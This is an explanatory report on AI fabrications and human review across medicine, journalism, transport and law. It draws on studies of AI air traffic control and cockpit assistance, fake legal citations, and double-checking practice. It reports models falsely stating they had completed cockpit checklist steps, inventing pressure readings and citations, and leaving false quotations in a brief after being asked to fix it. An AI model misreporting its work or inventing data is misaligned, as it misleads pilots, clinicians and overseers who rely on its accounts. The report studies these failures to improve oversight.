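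*Empowering Air Travelers* (2024) examined 40 AI-generated answers about the rights of Canadian air passengers. A tribunal has held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's wrong advice on this subject. The system in the study received the correct documents each time, but 11 of its answers (27.5%) contained something false or something the documents didn't support. With only 40 answers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 43%, and the technology is now old.

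### Language models as air traffic controllers

Controllers and pilots speak by radio in short, standard phrases, so a model can learn to sound like a controller fairly easily. Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, tested whether models could also give the right instructions. They transcribed 36 radio exchanges from a small Cessna's sightseeing flight over San Francisco Bay. They gave the pilot's transmissions, one at a time, to nine models that had to reply as the controller. They ran 540 conversations in all, using prompts that ranged from a brief description of the role to a long list of rules.

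GPT-5.5 rated a selection of the replies from 1 to 5. The models averaged about 4.1 for both callsign use and brevity, but only 2.1 for whether the instruction was operationally correct. In one exchange, the real controller ended radar service and told the pilot which frequency to use for Hayward, the next airport, while a model replied only "Roger". That sounds like a normal radio call, but it doesn't give the pilot the next controller's frequency.

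That reply came from a model with the longest list of rules. The model's earlier replies remained in the conversation it was given, and once it had answered "Roger" to one transmission, it tended to repeat that answer. When the researchers replaced its earlier replies with the real controller's words, it gave the correct frequency.

However, the real controller's words included wind and air-pressure readings, which led the models to give such readings too, but with invented values. Their average score for avoiding hallucinations fell from 2.9 to 2.4. Pilots use the pressure reading to set their altimeters, so a wrong one makes the aircraft appear higher or lower than it is. A pilot could not detect the error from the transmission alone, but could compare the value with the airport's recorded weather broadcast.

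A human expert also rated 180 of the replies.

| Quality of the reply | GPT-5.5's average rating | Human expert's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Callsigns | 4.43 | 4.86 |
| Standard phrasing | 3.24 | 4.30 |
| Correct instruction | 2.89 | 3.79 |
| Overall | 3.12 | 3.91 |

The expert gave higher ratings than GPT-5.5 throughout, and the gap was largest for the replies GPT-5.5 had rated lowest. The researchers had chosen replies partly for their low ratings, some of which were probably too harsh, so this gap isn't good evidence that people forgive errors in fluent radio speech. The expert could also see GPT-5.5's ratings, so the two sets aren't independent. Both the expert and GPT-5.5 rated the models higher on the form of a transmission than on its content.

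The models had no radar, no live weather and no information about other aircraft. A human controller with only a radio transcript would also have had to guess at many of the instructions. The low scores therefore show that the models often kept talking like controllers when they lacked the information to do the job, not that they reason badly about traffic. Six of the nine models were also fairly small, and these averaged 1.74 for correctness, compared with 2.71 for the three commercial models. Newer models may well do better, and the test covered only one flight, so it is weak evidence about busier airspace.

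Pilots routinely repeat a controller's instructions back, which catches many misheard numbers. This would do little to catch a wrong instruction from a model, because it only confirms that the pilot heard the instruction correctly. Ghazanfari and colleagues recommend keeping current models out of the control loop, but suggest that they could draft routine transmissions for human controllers. The controller would then have a few seconds to review each draft, but could check it against the radar screen, which the models in the test did not have.

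### Right in general, wrong for this aircraft

Some of the most misleading errors in aviation tests are statements that are true of most aircraft. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in a simulated cockpit on 73 emergencies, such as an engine failure or an electrical fire, in two kinds of light aircraft. The model read the instruments and operated the switches while a human pilot was assumed to be flying. To succeed, the model had to complete every required step without breaking a safety rule.

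GPT-5.6-sol had the highest success rate, at 72.6%. Across all the models, two-thirds of failed attempts achieved the essential outcomes but left some other step undone. GPT-5.6-sol broke a safety rule in fewer than 3% of its attempts.

The models were inconsistent, though. Each attempted every emergency three times, and GPT-5.6-sol succeeded all three times in only 53% of the emergencies. For ten of the 12 models, more than half of the steps they missed in failed attempts were ones they completed in another attempt at the same emergency. A pilot who had seen a model handle an engine fire correctly would have some reason to trust it, and might then not notice when it left out a step.

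Models also gave false accounts of what was happening. One described an active electrical fire warning as probably left over from a fire that was already out. Others stated at the end that they had completed steps they had never carried out. A pilot busy with the controls might accept either statement, but could check both by looking at the panel.

Yuan and colleagues read four models' reasoning from failed attempts and found that different models often gave the same wrong reason for departing from the aircraft's handbook. These reasons made sense as general knowledge about flying but contradicted the handbook for that aircraft. They were concentrated in four types of emergency, where even GPT-5.6-sol succeeded only 40% of the time, compared with 80% on a comparison set that the weakest models had found equally difficult. More capable models had improved less on these emergencies than on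 the others.

Brooker and Hughes found something similar with a question about ground handling, which asked where a particular airport manual requires safety cones around a parked aircraft. Every model got it wrong. Nearly all chose a cone at each wingtip, which is common practice, but the manual requires one under the tail. In the two questions with faulty answer keys, agreement among the models had exposed a human mistake, but here they agreed on the wrong answer. Asking a second model to check the first would therefore have helped with the faulty keys but given false reassurance about the cones, and only the regulation or the manual could show whether the models were right.

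The models in the cockpit test had no handbook, while a real pilot would have one or at least a checklist. Access to a handbook would presumably help, but it doesn't guarantee the right answer. In *A Pilot Study*, a simulator study by Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, a chatbot that could search the aircraft's manual gave two pilots flap advice that suits most training aircraft but not theirs, and both crashed. Five of the nine pilots who had the same chatbot but didn't consult it on that flight also crashed, so the advice may not have been decisive.

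### An accident with a human monitor

The best-documented failures of human monitoring in transport involve older kinds of automation. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software, which did not use a language model, had to recognise objects and predict their movements, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed.

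The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, and it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The operator had been looking down at a phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the crash. The board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

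The board also blamed Uber, which had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one and had done too little about automation complacency. A camera inside the car recorded the operator, but according to the board, Uber rarely used it to check whether its operators were watching the road. Many organisations that use AI drafts are in a similar position. Their software may record how long a reviewer had a draft open and whether they opened the source, but these records are useful only if someone looks at them.

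The comparison is limited because the Tempe operator had to notice a danger within seconds, while someone reviewing a maintenance instruction can stop and look things up. Investigators could also reconstruct what the car and the operator had done, because the car had stored its sensor data and the camera had filmed the operator. If a bolt failed because a model had invented its torque value, investigators would find the job card, but might not learn that a model had written it unless the airline had kept the earlier drafts.

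Mistakes that don't lead to an accident may be revealed through confidential reporting schemes, such as NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States and CHIRP in the United Kingdom. Crews and engineers use these schemes to describe errors and near misses without fear of punishment, and could also report being misled by a chatbot. But reports are voluntary, and a mechanic who never discovers that a chatbot invented a figure won't report it.

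### The Lancaster bridge image

Late on 3 December 2025, a small earthquake shook part of north-west England. A picture apparently made with AI then appeared on social media, showing what looked like serious damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, stopped trains over the bridge shortly after midnight and sent staff to inspect it. They found no damage, and the line reopened after about 90 minutes. The stoppage delayed 32 services.

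A parliamentary question asked what the government would do to prevent AI-generated images from stopping trains. In the written answer, *Railways* (Hendy, 2025), the transport minister Lord Hendy said Network Rail had treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public. Under its usual procedure, it slows or stops trains and sends staff to inspect, while checking the report against information from train drivers, security cameras and structural sensors. He didn't announce any new measures against AI-generated images.

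The existing procedure has the advantage of working even if nobody can tell a real picture from a fake one. Network Rail could look at the bridge instead of studying the picture for signs of AI. Strictly speaking, stopping the trains was a commission error, since Network Rail acted on false information. But it was hardly overreliance, because the company accepted a short delay while it checked and didn't take the picture as proof.

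The delay also did little harm compared with a possible crash. If a train crash on a broken bridge would be 10,000 times as bad as a 90-minute stoppage at night, stopping the trains is worthwhile as long as more than one such report in 10,000 is true. Ignoring such reports would make sense only if hoaxes became extremely common, although the same picture would cause far more disruption during the morning rush hour.

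The greater danger is that staff get used to hoaxes. People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear (the low-prevalence effect), so a controller who has stopped trains for twenty fake pictures may hesitate over a real one. Cameras and sensors on bridges would help because staff could check reports faster, which would shorten the delay from each false alarm and give them less reason to ignore the next.

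The railway sends someone to look when a picture is alarming, but this procedure offers no protection against a reassuring fake, which gives the railway a reason not to check. A contractor who skipped an inspection could submit AI-generated photographs of a sound bridge, or a report-writing tool could record that a support had no cracks when nobody had examined it.

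## Comparing what a missed fabrication costs in each sector

A false quotation in a newspaper and an invented torque value on a job card can get past reviewers for the same reason, but the quotation usually does far less damage. It helps to compare the number of fabrications that get through separately from the harm each one does.

### How many get through

Suppose an organisation produces N drafts. A share p of them contains a fabrication, and reviewers catch a share d of the faulty ones. Then:

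missed fabrications = N × p × (1 − d)

If a model fabricates in 2% of 1,000 drafts and reviewers catch 80% of the faulty ones, they miss four out of 20. If the organisation switches to a better model that fabricates in only 1% of drafts, but its reviewers relax and catch only half of the faulty ones, they miss five out of 10. One more faulty draft then reaches patients or readers, even though the new model produces half as many.

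Detection has to fall a long way for this to happen. After p halves, fewer faulty drafts get through than before as long as reviewers catch more than 60% of them. If p fell to 0.2%, only two fabrications would get through even if nobody checked the drafts. Complacency can therefore cancel out a modest improvement in a model, but not a more than fivefold reduction in p when reviewers start out catching 80% of faulty drafts.

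Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight successive ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents. About 25% of the citations from early models were fake, compared with 1.23% from a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o and 6.57% from GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases, which take longer to verify. A lawyer who upgraded from the oldest model would therefore have had more checking to do, even though a smaller share of the citations was fake.

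Models have improved since. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* summarises an analysis, reported by Nature, which found that the latest models invent almost no sources or none at all. Maxim Topaz, who led the audit of medical references, responded that fabricated references in papers have still risen since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones. The value of p should therefore be the rate for the models people actually use.

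To get from missed fabrications to harm takes two more quantities, the share of them that cause harm (h) and the average cost of each harm (C):

expected harm = N × p × (1 − d) × h × C

This version of the formula is accurate only if the fabrications reviewers miss are as dangerous as the ones they catch, which may be far from true. Suppose that 16 of 20 fabrications are trivial and the other four could injure someone. A reviewer who catches only the 16 trivial ones has the same 80% detection rate as one who catches all four dangerous ones and 12 trivial ones. Because a single detection rate for "AI errors" is a poor measure of safety, an organisation that wants to know its risk should work out the formula separately for each kind of error and add up the results.

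### When a check is worth its time

A check pays for itself if the harm it prevents costs more than the check. If g is the additional share of faulty drafts that the check catches, and T is its cost per draft, including any time wasted on false alarms, the condition is:

p × g × h × C > T

A hospital study gives a realistic idea of how long checking takes. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and Raban (2021) had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine at a children's hospital. When a second nurse checked the dose, the check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

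Suppose that checking an AI-drafted clinical note takes 6.4 minutes and staff time costs £30 an hour, so each check costs £3.20. If 1% of notes contain a fabrication, checks catch half of them, and one in ten of those caught would have caused harm, checking is worthwhile when the average harm costs more than £6,400. A serious reaction to the wrong drug could easily cost that much. If the model improved so that only one note in 1,000 contained a fabrication, the threshold would rise to £64,000, and the clinic might reasonably check only the parts of the note where errors are most dangerous, such as allergies and doses.

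Comparing a quotation with its source is much cheaper. If it takes a minute, it costs 50p at the same hourly rate. Suppose 1% of quotations are false, the check catches 95% of those, and half of the ones it catches would have done some harm. The check is then worthwhile if the average harm costs more than about £105. These inputs are made up, but they would have to be wrong by a wide margin for the check not to be worthwhile. A reporter on deadline may skip it for lack of time, but that's a poor reason for a publisher to allow it.

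Under this condition, high stakes can't justify a check that catches nothing, because no value of C is large enough when g is zero.

### What a second reviewer adds

Organisations often respond to missed errors by adding another reviewer. If two reviewers each miss 40% of fabrications and their misses are independent, they jointly miss 40% of 40%, or 16%. If they tend to miss the same ones, the joint figure is higher. For two reviewers with the same miss rate m, and a correlation r between their misses:

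joint miss rate = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

With m at 40%, the joint rate is 16% when r is 0, 28% when r is 0.5, and 40% when r is 1, where the second reviewer adds nothing.

Reviewers who read the same draft without its source can easily end up near the bad end of that range. Suppose 40% of the fabrications are plausible dates or quotations that nobody could detect from the draft alone, and the rest are obvious. Two careful editors working separately would both catch the obvious ones, but together they would still miss 40% because, like the five people who handled the job card, they relied on the same inadequate evidence.

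A second person can help a great deal when both people have access to the evidence. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked people to search 320 noisy images for a letter that appeared in few of them. People working alone found 40% of the targets. Pairs who worked without seeing each other's results found 71% between them, slightly more than the roughly 64% expected from two independent searchers.

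In Cymek's other experiment, the second person saw marks supposedly left by the first. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors. In the final part, targets still appeared but the marks did not. Second inspectors found about a third of these targets, much the same as people working alone, so their reduced effort did not measurably harm detection. But they could see the whole image, whereas an editor without the reporter's notes sees only the draft. Cymek also cites a study of document checking in which the second reviewer spent less time and missed more errors, though only when the first reviewer had been highly reliable.

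Independent checks are hard to maintain in practice. At the children's hospital, the rules required a second check for 3,563 of the doses, and staff complied more than 90% of the time. But only 1% of the doses got an independent check. In nearly all the others, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between the required checks and fewer errors, although the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower odds of an error to 21% higher. Doses that nurses chose to double-check when they didn't have to had fewer errors. That may be because nurses who volunteer for a check take it more seriously, or because they are more careful in general.

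Other research on hospital double-checks is no more encouraging. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review of 13 studies, found insufficient evidence that two nurses make fewer errors than one. Only three of the studies reported whether the nurses checked independently, as they should, so the review is a weak test of proper double-checking.

#### A second model as reviewer

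Asking another AI model to review a draft raises the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. This is close to what a reviewer does when comparing a claim with its source. The value of such a panel, in independent votes, is:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

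Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a φ of 0.391, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while nine independent models of the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when ten models all preferred the same one of two responses, their verdict was worth about 3.5 independent verdicts.

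The correct answers in Kohli's test were the majority views of 100 people, and people disagreed about many of the items. Models' errors may overlap less on plain matters of fact, but they still overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models' errors overlapped more, so better models won't necessarily be better at checking each other's work.

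Asking the model that wrote the draft to correct it is worse still. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose clerk caught fabricated quotations in a brief that Claude had drafted. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented the rulings they came from.

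### The three sectors side by side

A dagger (†) marks entries that rest on reasoning. The others rest on documented cases or studies, in some instances on a single case.

| | Medicine | Journalism | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers | The patient | The person misquoted, and readers | Delayed passengers; anyone on board or nearby in an accident† |
| How many people one error reaches | Usually one patient†; many if it influences a guideline† | Everyone who reads the article, including on sites that republish it | Passengers on 32 trains in Lancaster; everyone who flies on aircraft repaired from a faulty job card† |
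| How fast it acts | The same day for a wrong dose†; months or years for a false diagnosis† | On publication | Seconds in flight†; months or years in maintenance† |
| Whether anyone can undo it | Staff can correct the record, but copies may survive†; some injuries are permanent† | Publishers can correct the website but not the printed paper | Trains can restart; nobody can reverse a fatal crash† |
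| Who discovers it | Patients and other clinicians | Mostly people outside the newsroom | Staff sent to inspect; mechanics or accident investigators† |
| Independent check | The patient, a new test, or a recording if one exists | The recording, the original document or the speaker | The bridge or aircraft itself, its manual, live instruments |
| Safe default | Ask the patient or repeat the test, though delaying treatment can do harm† | Hold the story | Stop the train or ground the aircraft; nothing as simple in flight† |

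The transport column has the most daggers because researchers and reporters have documented few cases there in which an AI fabrication got past a reviewer. The fake picture of the Lancaster bridge collapse came from outside the railway, and OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* notes that the image caused no injury or physical damage. Concern about transport is based on the harm a fabrication could cause.

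The expected cost of a missed fabrication in transport is hard to estimate. Suppose half of all missed false quotations do £1,000 of damage, while one missed maintenance error in 100,000 leads to an accident that costs £500 million. The expected cost is then £500 for a quotation and £5,000 for a maintenance error. If only one maintenance error in ten million caused such an accident, its expected cost would be £50, and the ranking would reverse. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, because other safeguards catch many maintenance errors and no one has counted the ones that come from language models.

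The sectors also differ in how safely they can pause when someone doubts a piece of information. A newspaper can nearly always hold a story, and the worst result is usually that a rival publishes first or an issue is late. A railway can stop trains if the doubt arises in time. Doctors have a harder choice, because a patient with chest pain may be harmed by waiting as well as by the wrong treatment. But a doctor who doubts a note can often ask the patient, which takes less time than tracing a quotation or inspecting a bridge.

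A false diagnosis in a single record harms one patient, but an ambient scribe with a systematic fault could put the same kind of error into thousands of records. Each error would look like an isolated mistake to the clinic that found it.

### How errors come to light

All of these estimates depend on the number of missed fabrications. As with the newsroom scandals, nobody can calculate that number from the known cases without knowing what share of missed fabrications is eventually discovered.

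#### Hospital reports and patients

Figures for other kinds of harm suggest that this share may be low in hospitals. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, from the inspector general's office of the US health department (HHS OIG), examined whether hospitals had recorded harm that the office's reviewers found among patients insured by Medicare, the public scheme mainly for older people. There were 299 such events among 770 patients discharged in October 2018, according to Daily Briefing's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). The office surveyed hospitals about 266 of them, and 49% appeared in no incident reporting or surveillance system.

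An earlier HHS OIG review, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, estimated that incident reports alone captured a smaller share of harm events, 14%. Hospitals often did not pass on even the events they recorded. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that, of the 15 recorded events that hospitals were required to report to outside authorities, they had reported only five.

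None of this research was about AI. It counted harm to patients, which staff are more likely to notice than a false sentence in a note, so incident systems probably capture a smaller share of fabrications than of injuries.

Patients may be better at catching errors, provided they read their notes. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, surveyed 136,815 US patients with online access to their notes, of whom 29,656 responded. One in five of those who had read a note reported a mistake, and 40% of those who reported one considered it serious. The mistakes included wrong diagnoses, medicines and examination findings, much like those that ambient AI scribes now make. People who had found an error may have been more likely to respond, and some may have misread a correct note. Still, the survey predates the spread of AI scribes, so a clinic that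 starts asking patients about errors should expect many reports of errors that AI didn't cause.

#### Corrections and incident databases

Newspaper corrections are public, unlike most hospital incident reports and the confidential reports that transport staff file. People who have been misquoted also have a strong motive to complain, and in most of the newsroom cases above, someone outside the publication found the error.

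AI incident databases mostly collect what the news has covered. The OECD's monitor classes most articles about the Lancaster picture as evidence of an "AI incident", but it labels the BBC's article about the same event differently because the BBC's article describes a chatbot helping to analyse the image. Counting labelled articles could therefore give a different total from counting events.

Ibrahim and colleagues searched another such database, with 1,339 incidents, for cases of overreliance on AI. The number of these cases per year rose as AI spread, but their share of all incidents stayed fairly steady. The researchers counted an incident only when three language models all classified it as overreliance, and one researcher validated the models' ratings. Two of the three models came from OpenAI, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among three independent raters. The rising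 number could also reflect greater press interest in AI.

#### Court filings

Courts are a useful contrast because the opposing side has a reason to look for mistakes, and anyone can check whether a cited judgment exists. Courts also publish many of their decisions. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* says such errors are comparatively easy to track because of this openness and the penalties lawyers face.

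Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions involving AI-fabricated material, usually citations of cases that don't exist. The list had 99 entries in May 2025 (Hiltzik, *AI ‘hallucinations’ are a growing problem for the legal profession*, 2025). It had grown to an estimated 712 by late December (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and to 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

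That last figure comes from *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), which also reports that new cases have slowed. Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. He largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

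Some of the decline may come from delays in finding decisions. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years. The list had only 712 at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have added over 200 older decisions since then, and he will presumably find more from recent months. Judges also rule weeks or months after a document is filed, so current decisions partly reflect earlier AI models.

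The list gives only a minimum count of fabrications. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that an opponent's accusation isn't normally enough for inclusion, because the court must have found or implied that someone relied on fabricated material. *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, adds that many fabrications go unnoticed, that judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and that most US decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search. The list is also unreliable for comparing countries. The United States accounted for 1,116 of the first 1,600 cases, but Charlotin told Robert that his US coverage is strong because court information is more accessible there.

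Opposing lawyers don't always check citations, either. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side* (2026) describes a New York appeal in which lawyers for two opposing parties read a brief containing several apparent fabrications without alerting the court. One said she had concentrated on a different issue. In a Minnesota case, the opposing lawyer admitted that he hadn't reviewed the cited cases, and the judge found the fakes by looking up the most important ones. The blog post's author had at first seen little reason to chase citations on minor points, because doing so costs the client money. The side that pays for the check may gain little from it.

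Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, says that most of the listed decisions involve people representing themselves, who often can't afford a lawyer. Many also lack access to the commercial databases that lawyers use. When they don't check their citations, the other side's lawyers and the judge have to. Even so, a fake citation in court is more likely to be caught than a false sentence in a clinical note, because no opposing side checks the note and there is usually no public source to check it against.

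### Do higher stakes bring better checking?

People might be expected to check more carefully when an error could kill someone than when it could embarrass a newspaper, but comparing these sectors alone can't show whether they do. Doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts in the experiment on patient messages, and nobody has run a comparable test with newspaper editors or maintenance engineers.

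Experiments that vary the incentive give some support to the idea. In one at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, described in Scientific American, researchers paid people for correct answers and told them after each item whether they had been right. Both practices reduced people's deference to faulty AI, though neither eliminated it. A small cash reward is very different from a patient's life, but the effect is in the expected direction.

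However, people can defer to unreliable advice even when they believe lives are at stake. In another experiment the magazine describes, participants classified people in images as civilians or enemy combatants and decided whether to fire a missile. They saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction a drone strike causes. A robot then gave random feedback on each classification. The participants' first judgements were mostly accurate, but they changed their minds in most cases when the robot disagreed. The researchers believe the participants took the task seriously. The experiment had no similar group doing a harmless version of the task, so it can't show whether the stakes made people more careful.

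High-stakes work is often urgent, which makes checking harder. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 drug errors that staff could still have stopped when two nurses double-checked the medicine. All 29 reached the simulated patient, even though everyone understood what an error could do. In 14 of them, the nurses' exchange included the incorrect step, but neither nurse recognised it as wrong.

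Organisations respond to high stakes by writing more rules, but staff can follow a rule almost perfectly without making an independent check, as happened at the children's hospital. Network Rail's procedure was more effective because somebody had to go and look at the bridge once trains had stopped, regardless of how carefully anyone had studied the picture.

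## Methods that help reviewers catch fabrications

Network Rail has a procedure for sending someone to look at the evidence. Most people who review AI drafts have no such procedure, though they may get some training, a warning at the bottom of the screen or a redesigned interface.

Some of these methods help reviewers tell faulty drafts from good ones, but others only make them reject more of both. The most useful experiments therefore count both the errors reviewers accept and the correct output they reject.

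### Training and warnings

General instruction about AI seems to do little by itself. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' first trial had taken a 20-hour course and still did worse when ChatGPT's recommendations were faulty. Many chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which this warning did not significantly change how medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. In another experiment, discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of it in general, but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false statements.

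This is to be expected, because someone who knows that errors are possible still doesn't know which sentence to check. Peter Vandermeersch and Steven Rosenbaum both wrote about AI and already knew that language models make things up.

More specific information about where a tool fails looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which people read descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. They became better at detecting its errors and relied on it more appropriately in all three domains tested, so they weren't simply rejecting everything. A clinic could tell its doctors that their AI scribe sometimes invents allergies and normal examination results, and a newsroom could tell reporters that AI summaries may put paraphrases in quotation marks. Somebody has to find these failures first, and check again whenever the vendor changes the model.

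Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured how warnings and two other methods affected people's use of good and bad advice. They asked 400 people to answer two difficult logic questions from the US law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Everyone answered alone, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw plain advice. The others saw advice with a reminder to verify it, advice with the words the model was least certain of highlighted, or an argument that implied an answer without stating it.

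The table gives the results for the logic questions when a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| Form of the advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify it | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% |

The reminder did best overall and was the only method that significantly improved the ratio of good to bad advice followed, from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = .04). But Bo and colleagues made 12 comparisons of this ratio, nine of them on the jars, and a single significant result in 12 could easily be due to chance. They also point out that a constant reminder may lose its effect as people get used to it, and a doctor would see it on every note.

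### Thinking before accepting the answer

Cognitive forcing is a design that makes people think before they see or accept an AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several forms of it in decisions about nutrition. Depending on the design, people had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, wait for the suggestion, or choose whether to see it at all. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did. However, people disliked the most effective ones, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

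Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forms of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. Bo's experiment also suggests that answering first offers limited protection. All participants committed to an answer first, but those who saw plain advice still followed more than half of the bad advice that contradicted their answers.

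Writing tasks create another difficulty, because people can keep their own answer and add the AI's. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, asked 34 people to answer employees' questions from a reference document with a language model's help. The forcing designs had people read the document first, highlight text or formulate their own answer. They improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the damage from fabrications. Some people wrote a correct answer, then added the model's text even when the two conflicted. A clinical note written this way could record a prawn allergy in one line and no known allergies in the next.

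Answers in this experiment improved overall, so *Who Does What?* (2026) goes too far in citing it as evidence that cognitive forcing can worsen automation bias. The participants who had to formulate their own answers did use more of the model's text on tasks without that requirement. Ashktorab and colleagues think these participants were compensating for their earlier effort, but the requirement may simply have reduced their reliance while it applied.

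A larger experiment came closer to ordinary reviewing. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people assessed AI drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Each draft came with the AI's plan, and three of the plans had a fault, such as a missing step. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to say what the AI had assumed at one step of the plan, and another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth answered neither.

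People who considered the AI's assumptions judged the drafts most accurately and accepted the fewest faulty ones. Those who imagined a step failing did worst on both measures. But neither group differed significantly from the people who answered no question. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how often they rejected sound drafts, so there is no sign that the questions made people too suspicious.

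Adjusting the results for differences between people and tasks reversed the ranking. The question about assumptions now appeared to cut the odds of a correct verdict by more than half. This is hard to believe, because the adjusted analysis also made faulty drafts look easier to judge than sound ones, although people had judged the sound ones more accurately. Both reversals would follow if the analysis had accidentally counted wrong verdicts as right. If so, the question about assumptions may have helped, but the experiment is a weak basis for adopting it.

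Cognitive forcing is most likely to help when the reviewer has independent knowledge. A doctor who notes the main points of a consultation before opening the scribe's draft is more likely to notice an omitted CT scan or an invented diagnosis. In the experiment on patient messages, a doctor who first wrote down the most dangerous explanation for the child's symptoms might have thought of ketoacidosis. But an editor who hasn't read what Scott Shambaugh wrote can't recall it, and a mechanic can't deduce a torque value. The extra step also takes time on every draft, even accurate ones.

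### Explanations and links to sources

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that explanations can make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. They gave 308 US adults eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, each with an answer from a supposed AI system. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three web pages, both or neither.

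| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The study used questions that most people get wrong, so these rates are much too high to apply to ordinary work. The differences between the rows are more informative. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, and reviewers need both effects. Adding an explanation removed most of the sources' benefit on wrong answers.

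Sources are of limited help if people don't open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When the AI's answer was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. This comparison may overstate the benefit of opening sources, because people who already had doubts may have been more likely to click. People also took longer when they had sources, spending an average of 1.39 minutes on a wrong answer that came without an explanation, compared with 0.89 minutes when they had neither sources nor an explanation.

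Several participants said that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. This habit is reasonable if the sources are real and relevant, as they were in the experiment, but dangerous when a model has invented the references or linked to an unrelated page.

The links led to whole web pages, so people had to find the relevant part themselves. Linking each claim to the exact passage should make checking faster, because the reviewer can compare the two side by side. Research on explanations supports this indirectly. In five studies with 731 participants, described in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. The task, according to Blanchard and colleagues, was solving mazes, where following a proposed route can be much quicker than finding one.

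A link to the source passage would have exposed several errors documented in the BBC and EBU study, such as the tariffs on "fentanyl-related items" and the altered order of events in the Merseyside murder case. In a clinic, a link from the false nerve-damage diagnosis to the test result would have shown the word "null". A link to the recording would have let the doctor hear whether anyone had mentioned Prozac.

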